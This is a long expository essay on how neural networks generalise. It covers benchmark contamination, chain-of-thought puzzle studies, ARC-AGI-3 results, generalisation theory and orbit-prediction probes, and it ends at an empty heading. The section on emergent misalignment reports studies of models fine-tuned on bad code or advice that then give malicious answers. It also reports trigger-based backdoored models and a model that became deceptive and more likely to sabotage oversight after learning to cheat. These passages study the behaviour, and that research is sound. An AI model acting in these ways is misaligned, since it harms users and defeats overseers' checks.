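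Memory is most useful when a problem is unfair. The auditors closely examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, didn't solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. One test required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. While solving that problem, GPT-5.2 correctly wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible.

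Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a test of 500. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could have caused a rise of that size, but this doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the problems in that test were broken too.

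### A language model trained on letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained language models from scratch on artificial puzzles in order to know what the training text contained. The researchers were studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can look logical when they aren't. In one of the paper's examples, a Gemini model was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It wrote that 1776 is divisible by 4 and is a leap year, then answered that 1776 was a normal year.

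Each puzzle consists of four letters and usually two operations to apply in order. One operation, substitution, replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N. The other, rotation, moves the letters one place round, as if they were arranged in a circle. The model writes the result of the first operation, then the final answer. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter strings. The standard model had about 68,000 parameters, which is very few for a language model.

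Zhao and colleagues found that a model solved every puzzle when the test used the same combination of operations as the training data. They then trained a model on three of the four combinations, leaving out substitution followed by substitution. Its training data included substitution in both positions, but it solved only 0.01% of the puzzles that used the omitted combination.

The mistakes followed the training data closely. One model had learned only substitution followed by rotation. Zhao and colleagues gave it the letters HUSP and asked for two substitutions, which should give HUSP again because each one shifts every letter 13 places in the 26-letter alphabet. The model correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then rotated the letters and answered HFCU.

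Correct answers could also be misleading. A model trained on substitution followed by rotation still gave the right answer when the order was reversed, but its intermediate steps were wrong. The answer was right only because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. With a third operation, for which the order did matter, the model got nothing right.

Models trained on four-letter puzzles solved none with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Adding meaningless symbols to the puzzles also lowered accuracy, and adding more lowered it further. But a model could quickly learn a new combination from a few examples. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is mostly pattern matching from training and that it breaks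 down even when problems differ moderately from the training data.

The supporting theorem is similar to the domain-adaptation bound. It allows a large error far from the training data but doesn't imply one, so the claim depends on the experiments.

### Whether the result applies to large models

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the model was too small to support conclusions about reasoning in general. He also argues that the puzzles require calculation rather than reasoning, because the solver never has to choose between approaches. Large reasoning models often switch approaches when one isn't working. He also points out that people reason badly outside their own field, and that the study doesn't compare the models with people.

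Zhao and colleagues partly answer the question of size, since they found the same pattern in models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, that is, trained them further on a narrower set of examples. The table shows how many puzzles these models solved completely.

| Test | LLaMA3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same combination as in training | 100% | 100% |
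| Known operations, new combination | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| New operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation where training had two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations where training had two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Puzzle text altered, 5% noise | 32.3% | 10.0% |

The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of one narrow kind of puzzle. That much repetition may have taught the models to give one pattern of answer whatever the question. The table is good evidence of what such training teaches, but it doesn't show how a large model would handle a new puzzle if someone explained the rules. One of the tests was also impossible, because no learner could know what an operation's symbol meant if the training data never showed what the operation does.

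The training method also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to reproduce worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems itself. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used similar string puzzles and found that adding reinforcement learning after training on worked solutions substantially improved accuracy on new combinations.

Other experiments suggest that this has limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to write programs simulating bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills in new ways, such as a rotating box that also moves, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that involved a different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly. The mathematics study *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer.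 Its model often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one of the skills it had practised, but did poorly when a problem needed two together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

### Games with unknown rules

These were small models, and most of the experiments date from 2025. To test the largest models, the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. The main scores come from unpublished games and depend on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. People can solve all the games.

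When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two September scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own tools, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. With these tools, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the standard harness.

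ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

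A low score can also come from the test harness rather than the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol uses OpenAI's tools to complete all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Failures in the standard harness may therefore come more from lost working memory than from an inability to learn new rules.

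ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it probably didn't solve the games by trying moves at random. Its notes also contain rules and plans for particular games, written in a shorthand that it made up as it played.

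### Research-level mathematics

Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, have risen even further. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest set, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (98% according to OpenAI). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

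These scores come from different versions of Tier 4, which originally had 50 problems and has 43 after corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a score of 5% overall would have meant about 9% on the rest.

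### What the high scores leave open

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. The rules of the games were never published, so a model can't have memorised the solutions and has to work out the rules by playing. The mathematics results suggest the same, but it is harder to be sure that the training text contained no similar solution.

The games may not have been out-of-distribution. ARC Prize has also published some games of the same type. A developer could train a model on those, or on thousands of imitations, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. If it did, the secret games would be new cases from a fairly familiar source, much like a held-out test. Astra's success would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence that Astra can solve problems of a different kind.

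The scores also don't predict where the next failure will be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve, although OpenAI reported that it had already settled a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Anyone judging it by its mathematics would have expected a much higher score. Predictions of failure have also been wrong. ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, but Astra needed fewer.

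ARC Prize says that a top score on the test doesn't prove that a model has general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The test therefore can't show whether a model that learns such games quickly could also cope with a task whose goal is vague or whose rules change.

### Bad code and unrelated questions

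A small amount of extra training can also change a language model in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The control experiments suggest that fine-tuning on code alone didn't cause the change. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

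Betley and colleagues found the effect by chance and were surprised by it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 general questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When they asked a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars for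 ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 168 questions outside the subject of their fine-tuning, with eight answers to each question. The rate was 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sport. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, while the original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. The rate varied a lot from question to question and was generally highest for questions about safety and harm. The studies used different questions and models, so the differences between their rates mean little.

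This is similar to underspecification. A model that writes bad code but is otherwise normal would fit the 6,000 examples, and so would a model that behaves badly in general. The examples contain no questions about money or politics, so they don't determine how the model should answer those. As with the agents that ran past the coin, more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal which tendency the model has learned.

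### Why the change spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable themes. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In their account, GPT-4o had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and the bad examples used in fine-tuning made it do so more generally.

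Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them, and it still became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy".

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* suggests instead that fine-tuning damages the controls that normally hold back unacceptable answers. It cites as evidence that Betley and colleagues' models had also become less coherent.

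Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the fine-tuned ordinary version. If fine-tuning only removed the effects of safety training, it should have changed this version much less. But the model could have learned some restraint from its other training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning removed it.

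The problem seems easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse it in the model trained on insecure code. Preventing it may be harder. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose original training text had been changed to encourage good behaviour. They behaved better at first, but fine-tuning on bad examples still made them misaligned.

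Most of these experiments used wrong answers written by another language model, and real training data may be less harmful. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or had become slightly incoherent after it. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

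It may also be possible to predict which answers fine-tuning will change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning, and from this they could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But such a method covers only the questions someone has thought to include.

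Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a particular trigger. According to The Decoder, these models behaved normally without the trigger but became strongly misaligned when it was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

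## Networks that can memorise random labels, and why they generalise at all

A held-out test can show that a network is accurate on new cases from its training distribution, but not why. The usual explanation was that a model generalises when it isn't flexible enough to memorise its examples, because it can then fit them only by finding a real pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can't explain why modern image networks generalise, because the same networks can memorise labels that contain no pattern.

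### The random-label experiment

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, so one cat might be labelled "ship" and the next "frog". They then trained the same networks with the same settings.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
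|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

All three networks also fitted the true training labels perfectly. Random labels had no pattern to learn, so test accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. Training on them took somewhat longer but otherwise went smoothly. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels, even though ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes.

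When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The network evidently learned the pattern that remained and memorised the random labels.

Engineers often discourage memorisation with methods called regularisers, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. The small Inception network scored 89.1% on the test images with both of these and 85.8% with neither. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, but guessing would have scored 0.1%. Regularisers therefore help, but most of the networks' accuracy doesn't depend on them.

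### Why the classical bounds become useless

Hoeffding's inequality covers a model that was fixed before the test. Training chooses a model after looking at the examples, so classical theory uses a stronger guarantee that covers every model the network could become. With high probability,

|training error − true error| ≤ ε for all models in the class at once.

The margin ε shrinks with more examples and grows with the capacity of the class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that such a guarantee is possible only if the capacity is finite.

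Capacity doesn't depend on which labels are correct, so the same ε must cover both true and random labels. In the experiment, training on random labels produced a model with a training error of 0% and a true error of 90%, so ε must be at least 90 percentage points. The small Inception network also had a training error of 0% on the true labels, and its test error was about 14%. The theorem is still correct, but its upper limit on that network's true error is at least 90%, which is no better than guessing.

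In this experiment, training itself produced the models that had memorised random labels, so even the part of the class that training can reach isn't simple.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights turn each input into a single number, which places the inputs along a line. The network's graph has a kink just before each input. Working from left to right, we can choose the slope after each kink so that the graph passes through the next label. Each kink comes from one unit, which outputs zero for all earlier inputs and so leaves their fit unchanged. The kink positions and the slopes take n weights each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each cropped to 2,352 colour values, that makes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

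The number of parameters isn't the same as capacity, though. The family of curves sin(αx), which Sterkenburg and colleagues mention, has one parameter but infinite capacity. If positive values mean one class and negative values the other, then for any number of points, there is a set of that size for which every possible labelling is given by some α.

### Flat minima and small weights

If many models fit the training data perfectly, networks may generalise because of which of these models training finds. Two popular proposals are that training finds models with small weights, and that it finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss.

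The first proposal is true of linear models. If the weights start at zero, the usual training method finds the exact fit to the training data with the smallest norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. But when Zhang and colleagues tested such models on handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, so a smaller norm didn't mean a smaller error. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves that linear models with enough parameters can have almost no test error even if their weights are arbitrarily large.

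Flatness has a similar problem, because different weights can produce the same function. Suppose a unit computes v × max(ux, 0). At x = 1, it outputs 1 both with u = 1 and v = 1 and with u = 10 and v = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to v raises the output to 1.1 in the first case and to 2 in the second. The second version is much less flat, although both make the same predictions.

Such examples show that neither property fully explains generalisation, but either could still be a good guide in practice. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 image networks. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width and batch size, and trained each network to nearly the same low loss. They checked whether each measure ranked the networks correctly by generalisation gap, the difference between test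 error and training error. A measure's score is the share of network pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Measure | Score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along each path through the network) | 0.373 |
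| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| The true gap with random noise of about 2 points added | 0.714 |

The negative score for the number of parameters means that larger networks tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what you would expect from simply counting parameters. The stretching bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, did best, putting about 74% of pairs in the right order.

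*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that an average can hide complete failures. For example, a measure that is always wrong about the effect of adding layers can still have a respectable average if it is always right about the effect of adding data. The paper tests 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judges each by its worst result. Every measure had at least one change to the training set-up whose effect it always predicted in the wrong direction, so by this standard none was better than a coin flip.

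This standard is strict, but it seems right for an explanation. If flatness caused good generalisation in general, it shouldn't predict a change in the wrong direction whenever an engineer makes one particular change to the network. Most of the measures did reliably predict the effect of changing the number of training examples, but all of them predicted the effects of changing width and depth less well.

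Dziugaite and colleagues also show how a norm can appear in a valid bound without being a cause of generalisation. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes the norm ten times as large but leaves every decision the same.

### Double descent

Textbooks traditionally showed test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model becomes more flexible, test error first falls because the model can fit more of the real pattern, then rises because it also fits noise. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to models more flexible than they need to be to fit their training data perfectly, and found that test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent, though similar results go back to at least 1989.

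*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where a model can only just fit its training set. To see why, suppose a linear model has one weight and one training example, with an input of 0.1. The right answer is 0, but noise has changed the label to 1. The model can fit this label only with a weight of 10, so it outputs 10 for a new input of 1, where the right answer is still 0.

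If we now give the model 99 more inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, many sets of weights fit the example. The set with the smallest norm uses all the inputs, with weights of about 0.01 or less. On a new case with random inputs of the same size, its output is typically off by only about 0.1, so memorising the noise does little harm.

The peak also explains how more data can make a model worse. A model that easily fits 1,000 examples may be barely able to fit 2,000, which puts it at the peak.

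Double descent isn't universal. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work that found curves with any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning algorithm. The second descent shows that fitting the training data perfectly can be harmless, but it doesn't explain why training produces a harmless fit.

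### Bounds based on compression

A different kind of bound does give useful numbers for some large networks. Before seeing the data, one assigns each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For error rates, the version in Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

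This bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model h, allowing each a failure probability of δ × P(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for whichever model training produces. It is tightest for models that had a large weight P(h) before training.

One way to choose the weights is to give more to models that fit in a small file. If a network compresses to C bits with a method chosen in advance, Wilson replaces ln(1/P(h)) by C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, this gives:

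| Compressed size of the network | Percentage points added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 6.6 MB (1.65 million numbers of 32 bits, uncompressed) | 1,913 |
| 12.5 kB | 83 |
| 1.25 kB | 26 |
| 125 bytes | 8 |

Even with no training errors, the bound falls below 100% only if the file has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, or 18 kB here. The number of parameters doesn't matter if the network compresses well.

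This bound also separates learning from memorising. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, and reproducing a typical assignment takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed below that size, except by extraordinary luck. The bound then adds 107 percentage points to the training error, so it gives no guarantee. This is the correct result, because the network's true error is 90%.

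Researchers have made such bounds much tighter over time. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave informative bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. It used PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover the average error of networks drawn at random from a chosen distribution of weights. If the weights can vary without increasing the error much, they can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. This is one reason flat minima may be associated with good generalisation.

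*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended the approach to ImageNet but called its bounds "far from tight". It estimated that a sharp bound would require compressing a network to about 30 KiB, a tenth of the size it achieved. For a 30 KiB network with 90% training accuracy, the formula above guarantees an error of at most 36%, close to the 30% test error in the paper's example.

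According to Wilson, by 2022 researchers had a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) claims that compression alone can explain many of the ways networks generalise.

That claim goes a little too far, because the bound doesn't explain why training on real images produces networks that fit their data and compress well. It explains only why such networks must do well on new cases from the same source. Wilson suggests that as networks grow, flat and compressible solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. In one experiment he cites, researchers tried random weights until a network fitted the data. It generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way, so the usual training method isn't essential, at least in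 the cases tested. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better.

### The dispute over a theory

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to fit them too. Like the image networks, it can memorise noise but still learns a simple pattern when there is one. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones.

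Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation relies too heavily on calling the preferred models "simple". They know of no theorem that connects good generalisation to the simplicity of an individual model, whereas classical theorems connect it to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in.

The compression bound holds for any coding method chosen in advance, even one that gives the shortest codes to very intricate models, so it is not a counterexample even though it applies to an individual network. It works because only a few models can have short codes. Whether those models also fit real data depends on the world. Wilson accepts this, and says that real data tend to have short descriptions, as do the solutions that networks are biased towards.

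Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, tries to specify more exactly what structure the data must have. One candidate is that large features are built from smaller ones, as a face is built from eyes and a mouth. For artificial data with this structure, he shows that the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the number of input dimensions, whereas in general it could grow exponentially.

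Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are less satisfied with existing theory than Wilson but optimistic about what will replace it. They expect something like a branch of physics, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict average behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds. They give five kinds of evidence:

- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly
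- limits, such as infinite width, in which the mathematics becomes easier
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating performance to the size of the model and its training data
- ways to separate out the effects of training settings, so that engineers can tune them on a small model and use them on a large one
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks.

Some of this already helps engineers decide how to spend their computing budget. But Simon and colleagues also write that understanding "remains primitive", that engineers found most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Similar optimism was premature in 2018, when *Theory IIIb* announced that a satisfactory theory was emerging and claimed to resolve the puzzle of generalisation.

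The summary of *Do AI As Science Instead* (2024), Fluidity Audiobooks' reading of a chapter by the writer David Chapman, says that few AI experiments are meaningful tests of hypotheses. It calls the best research on training excellent science but says that the hypotheses tested are mostly irrelevant to the concerns of users and society.

Wilson argues persuasively that other models also memorise noise and show double descent, and that both are compatible with at least some existing theory. This claim is narrower than his title suggests, and he agrees that much about neural networks is still poorly understood. Simon and colleagues want to predict how training will go and what a network will learn, and a bound on the network's final error doesn't predict either.

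### Three different questions

The question of why deep learning works can mean why training succeeds, why test error is low on the same distribution, or when good performance carries over to another distribution. The random-label experiment separates the first two questions. Training succeeded even when the labels had no pattern to learn, so whatever makes training easy can't explain why a network generalises.

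Almost all the theories of generalisation in this dispute address the second question. Dziugaite and colleagues define the problem as explaining low error on held-out data from the same population. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption of a single distribution substantial, but say it isn't in question in this puzzle. Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence, none of which is a theory of when performance carries over.

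A preference for simple solutions can increase error on another distribution. Suppose all the COVID-19 X-rays in a training set come from a hospital that uses square markers, and all the others from a hospital that uses round ones. A rule that looks only at the marker makes no training errors and might take 100 bits to write down. With 20,000 images, the compression bound guarantees an error of at most 4.5% on new X-rays from the same collection. A rule that recognises the disease would probably take far more bits, so its guarantee would be weaker. But at a hospital that uses only square markers, the short rule would diagnose COVID-19 in every patient.

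Wilson argues that networks can make predictions far from the training data by learning which inputs to treat as similar. He gives the example of a network that correctly judges a face turned by 60 degrees after seeing only very different angles. This helps to explain such a success, but it doesn't let us predict which new inputs the network will handle correctly.

The domain-adaptation bound described earlier addresses the third question directly, but one of its terms requires labels from the new domain. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) gives a guarantee without such labels, for a simulated robot that has to avoid obstacles. Obstacles tended to be larger in the test than in training. After training in 5,000 environments, the robot had a guaranteed average success rate of 80.3% in the new ones. The researchers chose both distributions of obstacle sizes, so they knew how far apart the two were,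 whereas a hospital that buys an X-ray model usually doesn't know how much its patients differ from those in the training data.

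## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law of gravity

A model that had learned the rule behind its training data could make correct predictions far outside them, but a held-out test can't show whether it has. Planetary motion makes a good test case, because two different rules that give the same orbits are well known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

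F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as the tides or a planet pulled by two stars.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so predicting the next position was like predicting the next word in a text. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 109 million parameters.

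The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out positions. Compared with assuming that the planet would stay where it was, the model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every path was an ellipse. A network that continued ellipses without computing any force could therefore fit the data and do as well on the position test as one that used Newton's law.

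### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some rules over others when several fit the examples. Vafa and colleagues measure it by giving a trained network many small new tasks and observing how it extends each one to other inputs.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the researchers' simplest case to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out each move as "right", "left" or "stay". If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. The researchers train a network to predict the next call. They then give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network to output the label of the pad where the frog ends up. If the network keeps track of which pad the frog is on, it should output the same label for both sequences, whichever label that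 pad has. It should also often output different labels for sequences that end on different pads.

Repeating this with 100 sets of examples gives a score for each property, where 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart, although its top prediction for the next call was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high with few pads and fell as the row got longer.

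For orbits, six numbers take the place of the pad: the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. Vafa and colleagues chose a random weighted sum of these numbers and calculated it for one point in each of 100 orbits. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on those 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other orbits. After doing this 100 times, with a new weighted sum and a fresh copy each time, they could calculate how differently the copies treated any two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ:

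d(i, j) = average over the copies of [prediction for xᵢ − prediction for xⱼ]².

They did the same with an oracle, their name for a simple model that received the six numbers directly. If the network based its predictions on those numbers, pairs that were close for the oracle should have been close for the network too, but often they weren't. The network gave similar predictions for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities, and different predictions for orbits that were nearly the same.

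This comparison may have been unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network couldn't have worked out its mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried an easier version with two bodies of similar mass. They also gave the network two labelled points from each test orbit, but the result was still poor.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network more directly, by fine-tuning it to predict the force itself. They first used the planets of our own solar system, giving the true force for 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the strength of the force. To find the rule its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They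 ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance, and they always give a value between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force they can give is less than twice the weakest. In the simulations, the typical distance from planet to star ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Moving a planet from the near end of that range to the far end divides the true force by 19,600.

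The examples contained enough information to recover the law. The same search found Newton's formula in all five samples when applied to an oracle that received the true masses and positions and averaged the most similar training cases.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because all five were random samples from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. More likely, no short formula described the predictions well, and the search returned a different, poorly fitting formula each time. Either way, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

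A model's original training can help it with new tasks even when it scores low on the probe. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white tiles. On the probe, a transformer trained this way did no better than an untrained one. But when they fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more tiles on the board, the one trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

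### The same task for large language models

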